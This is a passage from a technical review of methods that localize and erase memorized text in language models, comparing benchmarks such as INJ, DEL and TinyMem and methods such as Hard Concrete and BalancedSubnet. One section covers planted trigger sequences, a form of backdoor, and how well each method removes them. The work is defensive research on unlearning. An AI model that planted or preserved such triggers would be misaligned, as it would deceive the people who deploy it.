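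LACUNA uses 5% because neither model memorized the details well enough with 1% or 2%. The INJ benchmark needs only 0.1% of the output vectors, but it stores a single sentence in them, while each group in LACUNA has 200 people. Because everyone in a group shares the same weights, LACUNA can show whether a method finds the weights for the right group, but not whether it finds the ones that store one person's phone number.

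Boglioni and colleagues used LACUNA to test unlearning methods, which change a model's weights to remove information. They measured whether the changes fell on the right weights, using an AUC where 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise of the three methods scored only 0.515, although it was good at stopping the model from giving the addresses. A method that was given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915. They did not test Hard Concrete or the other methods from the INJ benchmark, so Hard Concrete's high recall doesn't contradict the low scores on LACUNA.

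Finding the right weights may also be less useful for deletion than it sounds. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that no single set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result for synthetic facts planted in known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. Its localization method was almost always right (AUC 0.98), but the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene in only 17 of 36 cases. That figure is weak evidence about individual facts, though, because intervening through a small set of added weights worked better than changing the original ones in 35 of 36 cases, wherever the fact was stored.

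## Deleting one text and measuring what else is lost

The INJ benchmark covers only text that the experimenters planted. In 2023, Chang and colleagues also built the DEL benchmark (short for "deletion") to test the same methods on text that a model memorized in ordinary training. There is no correct list of neurons for such a text, so the experimenters switch off the neurons that a method selects and measure how much the model can still recite of the target and of everything else.

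### How the benchmark works

The test uses GPT2-XL and the two Pythia models, with the memorized texts that Chang and colleagues collected for each. For every text in turn, they follow these steps:

1. Run a localization method on the text to rank the neurons.
2. Set the top 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons to zero in every feed-forward layer except the lowest.
3. Measure the model's recall of the target text.
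4. Measure its recall of every other memorized text in the test set.
5. Measure its perplexity on 2,048 ordinary passages of 128 tokens each.

They leave the lowest layer alone because removing neurons there damages the recall of all texts.

The main measure of recall is accuracy, the share of the ending's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it has the true text up to that point. Let $a(x)$ be the intact model's accuracy on text $x$, and $a_{-N}(x)$ its accuracy after the removal of a set of neurons $N$. If $N$ is the set located for target $x$ in a test set $X$, then

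$$\text{target loss}=a(x)-a_{-N}(x),\qquad \text{control loss}=\frac{1}{|X|-1}\sum_{x'\neq x}\left[a(x')-a_{-N}(x')\right].$$

Suppose the model correctly predicts all 48 tokens of an address before the deletion and 20 afterward. For a second address the count falls from 48 to 36, and for a poem it stays at 48. The target loss is about 58 percentage points, and the control loss is the average of 25 and 0, or 12.5. A perfect deletion would have a high target loss and a control loss of zero. Chang and colleagues average both losses over all the targets. They also report edit distance, because one token can contain several digits of a number and accuracy doesn't measure how many of those digits are wrong.

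### Why zero the neurons instead of retraining them

An experimenter could also test a list of neurons by retraining their weights until the model stops producing the target. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that success at this kind of edit is very weak evidence of where the model stores the information. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly.

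To locate each fact, they used a technique called causal tracing. In one example, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then copy activations from the normal run into the noisy run, a few neighbouring layers at a time, to see which layers raise the probability of "Seattle" again.

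Next, they edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the output weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The tracing results barely predicted how well the edits worked. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

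ROME worked at almost every layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. At every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability. That supports the argument, because it means ROME can change a fact by editing layers where tracing doesn't find it. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts by lowering the true answer's probability, which is closer to what the DEL benchmark does. Across all five versions of the task and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override the information that other layers add.

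Zeroing a neuron can't cause this kind of override within a layer. Retraining neuron $j$'s output vector from $v_j$ to $v_j'$ changes the layer's output by $h_j(v_j'-v_j)$, and the optimizer can set the direction and size of that change. Zeroing the neuron always changes the output by $-h_jv_j$. Suppose the correct token has a margin of 12, and a neuron contributes nothing to it. Retraining could make that neuron contribute −13, and the model would stop reciting the address even though the neurons that supply the margin are unchanged. Zeroing the neuron would leave the margin at 12.

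Chang and colleagues conclude that zeroing neurons deletes a memorized text only if the right neurons were located. This is a little too strong, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Zeroing a neuron that helps the model track punctuation, for instance, could disturb later layers enough to stop recall, even though the neuron contributes nothing directly to predicting the correct token. The benchmark needs its control items to catch such cases.

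Maini and colleagues' greedy search looks for neurons whose removal changes the output, so a change after removal mostly confirms that the search worked. Hard Concrete and Slimming select neurons that are sufficient for recall, so removal is a more independent test of those methods.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that giving an edit more freedom can change the conclusion. They repeated an earlier experiment that had located truthfulness in 16 of the 1,024 attention heads of the language model Alpaca-7B. With the original intervention, which adds a fixed vector to each head's output, the located heads did far better than 16 random ones. But when they optimized the intervention separately for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each as effective as retraining the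 whole model.

Knowing where a detail is stored can still help. Boglioni and colleagues gave a very simple unlearning method the true locations of the personal details they had planted and let it change only those weights. It erased the target details and preserved the others better than the three standard methods they tested. However, they had planted the other details in separate weights, which the method was not allowed to change. In a model trained the usual way, the target details and the others may share weights, so knowing the location would protect the others less.

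### What the deletions erased

Chang and colleagues removed 0.5% of the neurons from Pythia-6.9B and got the results below. Losses are in percentage points, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text was 5.24 before the deletions.

| Method | Target accuracy lost | Control accuracy lost | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 | 0.58 |
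| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so all four methods found neurons that matter much more than average. All four also damaged the target text more than the controls. The learned masks erased the most of the target and did the most damage to other memorized texts.

Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since many of them may do little on any given text. Neurons that the same method located for a different text would be a stricter baseline. The control losses already provide this comparison, because every text is a target once and a control for all the others. With Hard Concrete, a text lost an average of 57.7 points when its own neurons were removed and 14.7 points when another text's neurons were removed. So about a quarter of the erasure would have happened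 with another text's neurons. The share is about 15% for integrated gradients and about 30% for Activations.

Before the deletions, Pythia-6.9B predicted 99.7% of the tokens in its memorized endings. After a Hard Concrete deletion at 0.5%, it predicted about 85% of the tokens in an average control, or 41 out of 48, a loss of 14.7 points. The benchmark required at least 90% for a text to enter the test set, so by that standard the average control was no longer memorized. Perplexity on ordinary text changed by about 10%. In GPT2-XL, the same method caused a control loss of 4.8 points and changed perplexity by about 1%, but the two models have different test texts, so the difference may come from the texts as much as from the models.

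After the Hard Concrete deletion, Pythia-6.9B still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens (20 of 48) when given the correct preceding text. It might recite less of the text unaided, because it would have to continue from its own errors. Hakimi and colleagues found 6,831 passages that OLMo-7B, another open model, seemed to reproduce when given the correct preceding text, but only 634 of them passed when the model had to write the passage unaided. Part of that drop comes from the second test's stricter threshold.

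A model that had never seen the text would also predict some of its tokens correctly, especially common words and the ends of familiar phrases. Chang and colleagues don't report how many, so we can't tell whether the remaining 42% is leftover memory or ordinary prediction.

### How small is a small set?

The percentages make the deletions look tiny. Removing 0.1% of the neurons from 47 of GPT2-XL's 48 layers means removing

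$$0.001\times 6{,}400\times 47\approx 301$$

neurons. For 0.5% of Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, the figure is

$$0.005\times 16{,}384\times 31\approx 2{,}540 .$$

That is about 53 neurons for each of the 48 tokens in the ending. Each neuron in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights, so the deletion disables about 21 million weights to remove less than half a page of text. The smaller deletion in GPT2-XL disables about a million weights.

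The experimenters chose these numbers when they fixed the length of the benchmark's list in advance, so the numbers don't measure how many neurons store a text. If a text needed only 50 neurons, the experiment would still remove 2,540, and the other 2,490 might be useful for something else.

### Comparing the methods at equal erasure

Chang and colleagues describe integrated gradients as the best method at preserving other texts and the learned masks as the best at erasing the target. The methods removed the same number of neurons but erased very different amounts of the target. Erasing more of the target would usually damage everything else more, so part of the difference in preservation may be due to how much each method erased rather than how precisely it chose its neurons.

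Chang and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal erasure, but their results make it possible. Hard Concrete at 0.1% erases roughly as much as integrated gradients at 0.5%:

| Model | Target lost, Hard Concrete at 0.1% | Control lost, Hard Concrete at 0.1% | Target lost, integrated gradients at 0.5% | Control lost, integrated gradients at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 29.2 | 3.8 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
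| Pythia-2.8B | 29.0 | 3.7 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 34.6 | 2.4 | 40.8 | 3.4 |

Integrated gradients erases slightly more than Hard Concrete in each model. To compare them at equal erasure, we can estimate Hard Concrete's control loss by linear interpolation between its results at 0.1% and 0.5%. In Pythia-6.9B, the estimate is about 5.0 points for Hard Concrete, compared with 4.9 for integrated gradients. The corresponding figures are about 3.1 and 3.4 in GPT2-XL, and 4.1 and 2.1 in Pythia-2.8B.

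When both methods removed 0.5% of the neurons from Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete damaged the controls by 9.8 points more than integrated gradients did. Nearly all of that gap disappears at equal erasure, so differences in how much each method erased explain almost all of it. In GPT2-XL the gap was 1.4 points, and at equal erasure it slightly favours Hard Concrete. Integrated gradients remains clearly more precise only in Pythia-2.8B. Differences in erasure explain about three quarters of the original 8.4-point gap there, but at equal erasure Hard Concrete still does about twice as much damage to the controls.

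The changes in perplexity follow the same pattern. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete at 0.1% changed perplexity by 0.16 and integrated gradients at 0.5% changed it by 0.37. In GPT2-XL, the changes were 0.03 and 0.05. Hard Concrete did more damage only in Pythia-2.8B, where it changed perplexity by 0.23 and integrated gradients changed it by 0.18.

Hard Concrete achieved this with a fifth as many neurons, about 500 instead of 2,540 in Pythia-6.9B. But removing 0.5% of that model's neurons instead of 0.1% doubled the target loss and nearly quadrupled the control loss. The neurons it ranked lower seem much less specific to the target, which is a reason to remove only as many as the deletion needs.

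The share of neurons removed doesn't explain every difference between the methods. With 0.1% of the neurons removed from Pythia-2.8B, Slimming and integrated gradients erased almost the same amount of the target (17.4 and 16.7 points), but the controls lost 3.3 points with Slimming and only 0.9 with integrated gradients. Activations also looks imprecise. With 0.5% removed from Pythia-6.9B, it erased less of the target than Hard Concrete did with 0.1% removed, and it damaged the controls about twice as much.

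These comparisons use averages, and two methods with the same average erasure may have erased different texts. Chang and colleagues don't report standard errors for the DEL results, so a half-point difference in control loss means little. The comparison also covers only target losses of about 30 to 40 points, so it doesn't show how much the controls would lose if integrated gradients removed enough neurons to match Hard Concrete's 57.7.

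### Which other texts the model forgot

For GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues sorted the texts by category and drew a grid with a row for each target and a column for each text. Each cell shows how much accuracy the model lost on the column's text when they removed the neurons for the row's target, which made up 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

With Hard Concrete, deleting one mailing address caused substantial losses on other addresses. Poems, Shakespeare and Bible verses also affected one another. In the full grid, these effects extended to book quotations and sayings of famous people. The order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets seemed to depend on the same small set of neurons.

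The literary texts may be linked because they appear together. Chang and colleagues found several web pages that collect famous quotations from different poems and books, and GPT2-XL's training data may contain many such pages. The model could then have learned the quotations partly as a group.

The other localization methods produced similar patterns, so the overlap is probably not specific to Hard Concrete. But the overlap may still reflect imprecise methods rather than shared neurons.

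For someone who deletes a private address from GPT2-XL, the average control loss of 4.8 points probably understates the damage to other addresses.

Later papers have cited this finding, sometimes in stronger terms than the results support. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) takes it as evidence that functions inside a language model are intertwined, which is reasonable. Boglioni and colleagues write that the located neurons are "largely shared across memorized sequences rather than sequence-specific", and argue that they are therefore too diffuse to serve as a correct answer for testing unlearning. But Chang and colleagues measured lost accuracy, not how far the lists of neurons overlap, and in GPT2-XL, Hard Concrete's deletions reduced accuracy on the target about twelve times as much as on the average control. It would be closer to their findings to say that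 the neurons are partly shared, mainly among related texts.

Hakimi and colleagues added a control that the DEL benchmark lacks. For each edit, they test other contexts in which the next token should be the same as in the target. If deleting an address means that the model no longer produces "Street" after "Wall", the edit has suppressed the word rather than the memorized address. Testing on a list of memorized texts might miss this, because few of them would contain that word.

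### One layer or many

The main test removes a few neurons from nearly every layer. In GPT2-XL, a 0.1% deletion removes 301 neurons. To see whether a text might be concentrated in one layer, Chang and colleagues instead removed 301 neurons from a single layer, or 4.7% of that layer. They did this for each layer in turn, choosing the neurons with the highest integrated gradients scores.

Spreading the removals over 47 layers erased more of the target than concentrating them in any one layer except the lowest, where they also heavily damaged the controls.

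They also tried deleting five times as many neurons from a single layer, or 23.5% of it. Except in the bottom layers, this still erased less of the text than deleting 0.1% of the neurons in each of the 47 layers. They got similar results when they ranked the neurons with Zero-out or Activations. They conclude that the memory of a text is distributed over many layers, and that only a few neurons in each layer account for most of it.

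The result is good evidence against storage in any single feed-forward layer. If one layer held the whole text, removing almost a quarter of its neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, should have erased it. But Chang and colleagues compared only deletions from one layer and from 47. A text held by five neighbouring layers would also remain after most single-layer deletions, yet it would be much more localized than "distributed over many layers" suggests. Removing the same 301 neurons from blocks of five or ten layers would test this.

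### Do the two benchmarks agree?

Chang and colleagues find that the INJ and DEL benchmarks rank the five methods consistently. Hard Concrete does slightly better than Slimming, followed by Zero-out and integrated gradients, with Activations last. They used t-tests to compare the two learned masks, Hard Concrete and Slimming, with integrated gradients on target loss, in six combinations of model and share of neurons removed. Hard Concrete's lead was significant in all six and Slimming's in five. The exception was Pythia-2.8B with 0.1% of neurons removed, where Slimming and integrated gradients erased almost the same amount.

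If the methods that find planted neurons also erase more of the natural text than other methods do, then how much a method erases is probably a reasonable sign that it has found relevant neurons.

The agreement is strongest at the top of the ranking. Lower down, the order depends on the setting. Zero-out erased more than integrated gradients in GPT2-XL, but less in Pythia-2.8B. In the Pythia models, Activations sometimes beat integrated gradients at finding planted neurons, but it always erased less of the natural text.

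The two benchmarks also agree only about the target. Integrated gradients would rank first if the methods were compared by control loss with equal numbers of neurons, but the INJ benchmark can't provide such a ranking because it has no control items. The agreement therefore supports the claim that the masks find neurons the target depends on, but not that those neurons belong to the target alone.

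### What the test leaves out

Chang and colleagues list their reliance on zeroing as a limitation. They did not try path patching, an alternative that changes the signal along one connection between two components and leaves their other connections alone. A neuron can be important for the target through one connection and for a control through another. Zeroing the neuron breaks both connections, but path patching could in principle distinguish them.

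They also acknowledge that their choice of controls is debatable, since they count every other memorized text as something the model should keep. Reporting the losses on related and unrelated texts separately would let readers decide which losses matter.

A deletion can also fail because the model recalls part of the text through attention, while the search covers only feed-forward neurons. *Guess or Recall?* traced the attention weights most important for verbatim memorization to short-range connections in the last layers. Those connections control the exact wording of the output.

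The benchmark's main numbers still come from three models released between 2019 and 2023. No one appears to have published a run of it on a newer model, although the code and the lists of texts are public. Later researchers have mostly built new tests with different models and measures of success, so their results can't be compared directly with the 57.7 and 14.7 points for Pythia-6.9B.

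## Removing many items at once, weight by weight

The DEL benchmark erases one text at a time by switching off whole neurons. A company that finds several hundred copyrighted passages in its model would have to repeat the search for neurons for each passage, and each deletion of 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B would disable about 21 million weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues (ICLR 2025) introduced methods that erase a whole set of memorized items in one operation and switch off individual weights instead of whole neurons.

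Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 methods. Three change how the model trains, three fine-tune the finished model on further data, and eleven locate parts of the finished model and set them to zero. Five of those eleven are the neuron methods that Chang and colleagues had tested. The other six remove weights. Sakarvadia and colleagues devised five of these and adapted the sixth, a greedy search, from Maini and colleagues.

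### How the weight masks work

Zeroing one weight usually changes a layer's output less than removing a whole neuron. The three-neuron layer in the first section had the output (4, −1). Removing its third neuron, with activation 0.5 and output vector (4, −2), changed the output to (2, 0). Zeroing only the 4 in that vector gives (2, −1), so a text that depends on the second component is unaffected. But the list of candidates is much longer, since Pythia-6.9B has 6.9 billion weights and only about 524,000 feed-forward neurons.

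Subnet, one of the new methods, learns which weights to remove:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Set the highest-scoring weights in each layer to zero, so that the model loses a number of weights fixed in advance.
3. Run the edited model on a memorized text and measure its loss.
4. Adjust the scores so that the next choice of weights raises this loss further, and repeat.

The original weights never change, only the scores. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $m$ for the mask and $\mathcal L_{\text{mem}}$ for the loss on the memorized set, the objective is

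$$\max_{m}\;\mathcal L_{\text{mem}}(m\odot\theta)\qquad\text{with exactly }K\text{ entries of }m\text{ equal to }0 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each weight is multiplied by its own mask value, which is either 0 or 1.

An on-off mask is hard to train. A small change in a score has no effect at all unless it moves a weight across the cut-off, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Subnet uses a workaround called a straight-through estimator. The model runs with the real on-off mask, but the gradient calculation treats each mask value as if it could vary smoothly:

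$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial m_j}=\theta_j\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial(m_j\theta_j)} .$$

This number estimates how much the loss would change if weight $j$ were turned up or down, and the method uses it directly to update the weight's score. It also updates the scores of removed weights, so Subnet can restore a weight it removed by mistake, which the greedy search never does.

Subnet's objective has the gap that the earlier mask methods had, since it contains no loss on any other text. BalancedSubnet adds one, $\mathcal L_{\text{other}}$, measured on randomly chosen sequences:

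$$\min_{m}\;\; w\,\mathcal L_{\text{other}}(m\odot\theta)-(1-w)\,\mathcal L_{\text{mem}}(m\odot\theta) .$$

The setting $w$ determines how much damage to ordinary text is allowed. At $w=0.5$, raising the memorized loss by 1 justifies raising the ordinary loss by up to 1. At $w=0.9$, the memorized loss has to rise by 9 to justify the same rise in the ordinary loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues similarly combined two opposing losses in their neuron masks for private data.

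Both formulas follow Sakarvadia and colleagues' prose description. Their pseudocode for Subnet appears to omit the minus sign needed to maximize the loss.

### Erasing 505 texts from Pythia

For their test on larger models, Sakarvadia and colleagues used the 505 memorized texts that Chang and colleagues had published for each Pythia model. They counted a text as memorized only if the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 40 exactly. By this stricter standard, Pythia-6.9B had memorized 89.3% of its texts and Pythia-2.8B 53.5%.

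These are the results for Pythia-6.9B at the end of its training. The times are for the whole set.

| Method | What it removes | Texts still memorized | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 89.3% | 19.5 | – |
| BalancedSubnet | weights | 6.5% | 22.7 | 4 minutes |
| Subnet | weights | 3.2% | 29.4 | 7 minutes |
| Durable | weights | 6.1% | 33.1 | 10 seconds |
| Greedy search | weights | 1.4% | 34.6 | 10 hours |
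| Activations | neurons | 7.1% | 25.5 | 21 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | neurons | 13.7% | 27.0 | 1 minute |
| Slimming | neurons | 58.0% | 20.1 | 6 seconds |

Durable, another new method, removes the weights in each layer that have the largest gradients on the memorized set. Zero-out and integrated gradients are missing because they were too slow or needed too much memory. The perplexities come from a different sample of text than Chang and colleagues used, so they can't be compared with the 5.24 in the DEL benchmark.

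BalancedSubnet cut the number of memorized texts from 451 to 33 and raised perplexity by 17%. Hard Concrete left 69 texts memorized and raised perplexity by 39%. Sakarvadia and colleagues think BalancedSubnet succeeded partly because it removes weights instead of neurons, which they consider more precise.

The paper's own table suggests that the extra loss term matters more than the choice between weights and neurons. BalancedSubnet, Activations and Durable all left 6% to 7% of the texts memorized, so they can be compared at nearly equal erasure. Activations, which removes neurons, did far less damage than Durable, which removes weights. In Pythia-2.8B, Subnet and BalancedSubnet both left 9% to 10% of the texts memorized, but perplexity rose by 8.1 with Subnet and by 1.0 with BalancedSubnet. The two methods differ mainly in the extra term. The comparison doesn't include a neuron mask trained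 with the same term, which would show how much the choice of unit contributes.

The methods also received different amounts of tuning. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried up to 72 combinations of settings for BalancedSubnet, 24 for Subnet, 18 each for Hard Concrete and Slimming, five for Activations and one for the greedy search. For each method they reported the run with the best combined change in memorization and perplexity, the two quantities in the table. A method with more attempts is more likely to produce one good run. The extra attempts probably don't account for BalancedSubnet's large lead over Activations, but they might account for some of the smaller differences.

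### How many weights, and how much damage

On the Pythia models, Subnet and BalancedSubnet removed roughly 2% to 10% of all weights. In Pythia-6.9B, that is 140 to 690 million weights, or about 0.3 to 1.4 million for each memorized text in the set. The greedy search was set to remove only one weight in 100,000, or about 69,000 in the same model, but it erased more of the memorized texts than they did and did far more damage to the model's performance on ordinary text.

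Removing only a few weights doesn't necessarily affect only the memorized texts. As printed, the greedy algorithm subtracts the loss on the memorized texts from the loss on ordinary text, takes the gradient, and removes the weight where that gradient is largest in magnitude. A weight that is important for ordinary text can therefore score as high as one that is important for the memorized texts, which may help explain the damage.

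The experimenter sets in advance how many weights BalancedSubnet removes, as in the DEL benchmark, so its large cut also doesn't show how many weights hold the texts. The added loss term pushes the method to make up the required number with weights that ordinary text hardly uses, and many of those may have nothing to do with the memorized set.

The measure of success is also lenient. An edited model that gets one of 40 tokens wrong no longer counts as having memorized the text, even if a reader would recognize the passage at once.

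### Triggers that the neuron methods left in place

The contrast was sharper for the planted sequences in TinyMem. In the four-layer Wikipedia model, the trigger worked every time before the edits and still did after each of the five neuron methods. BalancedSubnet reduced its success rate to zero and raised perplexity from 63 to 72.

Poorly chosen settings probably don't explain why the neuron methods failed. The rule for choosing the best run added a 100-point penalty to any run that did not reduce memorization at all. It would have picked a setting that removed every trigger unless that setting at least tripled the perplexity. However, the table gives Slimming and Zero-out exactly the same perplexity and running time, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

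The failure was also limited to the Wikipedia model. In the four-layer model trained on multiplicative sequences, Activations and integrated gradients removed the triggers completely, and Hard Concrete left 0.2%. When the planted items were noise instead of triggers, all five neuron methods brought the Wikipedia model's 13% down to zero. Activations took less than a second and raised perplexity by only 2.

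Removing a trigger is closer to removing a rule than to erasing an example. For the number-sequence models, Sakarvadia and colleagues even tested the triggers on sequences held out of training.

Fine-tuning was the strongest alternative to BalancedSubnet. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained the Wikipedia model for five more epochs on its ordinary data, the triggers stopped working, as they had with BalancedSubnet, but perplexity fell to 57.6 instead of rising to 72. Fine-tuning took about an hour, compared with 15 minutes for BalancedSubnet. The researchers rejected fine-tuning as too slow and did not try it on Pythia, where the difference in time would probably be much larger.

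### Single weights or whole channels

Research on image classifiers supports the opposite choice of unit. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a different standard for success, which is that the edited network should treat the removed images as a network retrained without them would. A clear photograph of a cat should still be classified as a cat, because the retrained network would recognize it too. It is therefore an error for accuracy on the removed images to be either lower or higher than the retrained network's.

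They score each weight by its value times its gradient on the images to be removed:

$$s_j=\left|\theta_j\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta_j}\right| .$$

A weight's score is the size of the quantity that the straight-through estimator uses, and it estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero. A channel's score is the average score of its highest-scoring weights. The method resets the top-scoring channels, up to about 30% of the network's weights, to random starting values and then trains the reset weights on the remaining images.

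To compare the options, they removed a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from two classes, from a ResNet-18 network. The figures are percentage-point differences from the retrained network.

| Score | Unit | Accuracy on removed images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | single weights | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| Gradient | channels | +12.3 | −1.6 |
| Weight × gradient | single weights | −15.1 | −11.6 |
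| Weight × gradient | channels | −1.6 | −4.4 |

With the better score, choosing single weights ruined the network, while choosing whole channels came close to the target. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues suggest that every score is an error-prone estimate, and that averaging within a channel reduces the errors. With the plain gradient, choosing channels gave worse results on the removed images than choosing single weights, so larger units don't always help.

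This doesn't directly contradict the Pythia results, because BalancedSubnet learns its scores over many rounds while checking ordinary text, whereas this method computes them once. Finer units may help only when the method can correct its mistakes.

The same experiments are a hard test of Maini and colleagues' greedy search. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues ran it on each removed image, reset all the channels it found (about 16% of the weights), and trained them again on the remaining images. Accuracy on the removed images ended 13 points above that of the retrained network. Evidently, channels other than those that flip an image's label when removed also retain something about the image. Resetting randomly chosen channels instead, matching the number in each layer, left accuracy 19 points too high, so the search did find channels that matter more than average.

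When the removed images came from all ten classes, it hardly mattered whether the score used those images. Choosing channels by weight size alone left a gap of 1.3 points on the removed images, compared with 0.7 for the full method. The full method seems mostly to have found channels that are important for all images here. A method can therefore erase a set successfully without locating where its members are stored, and this is more likely when the set is larger and more varied.

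### Memorized text outside the set

Someone who removes 505 texts from Pythia-6.9B may want the model to keep thousands of other memorized texts. In their result tables, Sakarvadia and colleagues report the share of the removal set that the model still recites, its accuracy or perplexity on held-out text, and the running time, but not whether it keeps the other memorized texts. BalancedSubnet's added loss term uses random sequences, so nothing in its training specifically protects memorized text.

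Low perplexity after an edit doesn't show that other memorized passages survived, because memorized text is too rare to affect it much. Suppose that 1% of the test tokens belong to memorized passages, which the intact model predicts with a loss near zero. If the edit erased all of those memories and the loss on them rose to 3, about the average for ordinary text, the overall loss would rise by 0.03 and perplexity would go from 19.5 to about 20. In the DEL benchmark, Hard Concrete changed Pythia-6.9B's perplexity by only 10%, while accuracy on the control texts fell by an average of nearly 15 points.

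Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, measured memorized text outside the removal set, but they wanted to suppress verbatim recall in general, not just a list of items. Their method suppressed BalancedSubnet's target texts about as well as BalancedSubnet did, and it suppressed far more of the memorized text that neither method had targeted than BalancedSubnet did. This suggests that BalancedSubnet leaves a good deal of other memorized text in place, which is desirable when only certain items should be removed. But the comparison is relative and doesn't establish that most of that text survives.

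The method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Some directions are very sharp for a single memorized example, but each example has its own sharp directions, so averaging over many examples hides them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 50 for one memorized text and 0 for the rest. The averages are 1 and 0.05, so the direction that matters for only one text looks almost flat on average.

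Merullo and colleagues therefore remove the flattest directions from the feed-forward weight matrices. For a matrix $W$, they collect the vectors that enter it and the gradients at its output, over about 20 million tokens of training text. The main directions of the gradients, $u_i$, have strengths $\lambda_i$, and those of the inputs, $v_j$, have strengths $\mu_j$. The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the curvature of each pair. They keep the pairs with the largest products, until these account for a chosen share of the total, and rebuild the matrix from those pairs alone:

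$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}}\left(u_i^{\top}Wv_j\right)u_i v_j^{\top} .$$

Each piece is a pattern spread over the whole matrix, so the method doesn't remove individual neurons or weights. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, memorized text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than other text did. Other text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly than memorized text did.

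The edited model had lower perplexity than one edited with BalancedSubnet, but it became consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still reason logically and answer questions when the prompt contained the answer. Merullo and colleagues found that the tasks that got worse were those whose data had most strongly activated the removed directions. They conclude that arithmetic and factual recall rely on narrowly used parts of the weights, even when the particular sum or fact isn't memorized. Perplexity would have revealed little of this loss, so these abilities should be tested separately when memorized text is removed in bulk.

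### A shared mechanism in attention

Erasing many texts together may work partly because the model uses the same components to recall them. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, from September 2026, provides some of the best evidence of this sharing. It studies 64 memorized sequences in each of several Pythia models, excluding code and repetitive text. Half of the sequences have more than five copies in the training data, and half have five or fewer.

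They scored each weight by how much its changes during training had helped the model learn the sequences. At a saved checkpoint $s$, the score of weight $j$ for sequence $x$ is

$$I_{s,j}(x)=-\,\Phi_{s,j}(x)\,u_{s,j}(x),$$

where $u$ is the amount that training on $x$ subtracts from the weight, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the training step. If the gradient is 0.2 and training subtracts 0.01, the score is −0.002, meaning that this weight's change lowered the loss by 0.002. The researchers simulated the training steps by inserting the sequences into a batch at each checkpoint. They then added up the scores over checkpoints and sequences and set the weights with the most negative totals to zero.

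In Pythia-1B, removing one weight in 50,000, or at most about 20,000 weights, stopped the model from reciting any of the sequences. The loss on unmemorized text rose by less than 0.1, which is a rise in perplexity of up to about 10%. The researchers left the embeddings out of this search. The embeddings had high scores, but removing them damaged the model's performance on ordinary text as fast as it damaged recall.

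Scores from the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps were already good enough for choosing which weights to remove, provided the researchers removed ten times as many. The model could recite few of the sequences at that point, so weights that mattered that early are more likely to be used for many texts than to store the wording of any one.

Most of the removed weights were in attention layers, so the researchers tried switching off single attention heads. Zeroing one head in the first layer of Pythia-1B left only six of the 64 sequences extractable. It also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, which is about a 28% increase in perplexity, so the model relies heavily on that head for more than these sequences. The same approach worked in the smaller models but failed in those with 1.4 billion parameters or more, which may have more than one copy of the mechanism.

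If recall of 58 out of 64 unrelated passages depends on the same head, that head cannot be specific to any of them. The study tested the weights on the same sequences it had used to score them, and its control texts were not memorized. One could easily score the weights on half of the sequences and test them on the other half. If recall of the second half also collapsed, the method would be removing the ability to recite, and erasing one address would also remove every other memorized text.

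Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, had found a similar attention head in a low layer of a small GPT-Neo model that seemed especially involved in memorization. It attended mostly to rare, distinctive tokens, and changing a few such tokens early in the prompt was often enough to corrupt the whole continuation. Memorized paragraphs also produced larger gradients in the lower layers than other paragraphs did, and fine-tuning only the weights with large gradients could make the model unlearn the memorized paragraphs.

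This suggests how one head could matter for so many texts. If it picks out the unusual words that identify a passage, the model relies on it to recognize any passage, and the continuation could be stored somewhere else. *Guess or Recall?* cites an account consistent with this, in which the lower layers encode a few influential tokens and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability.

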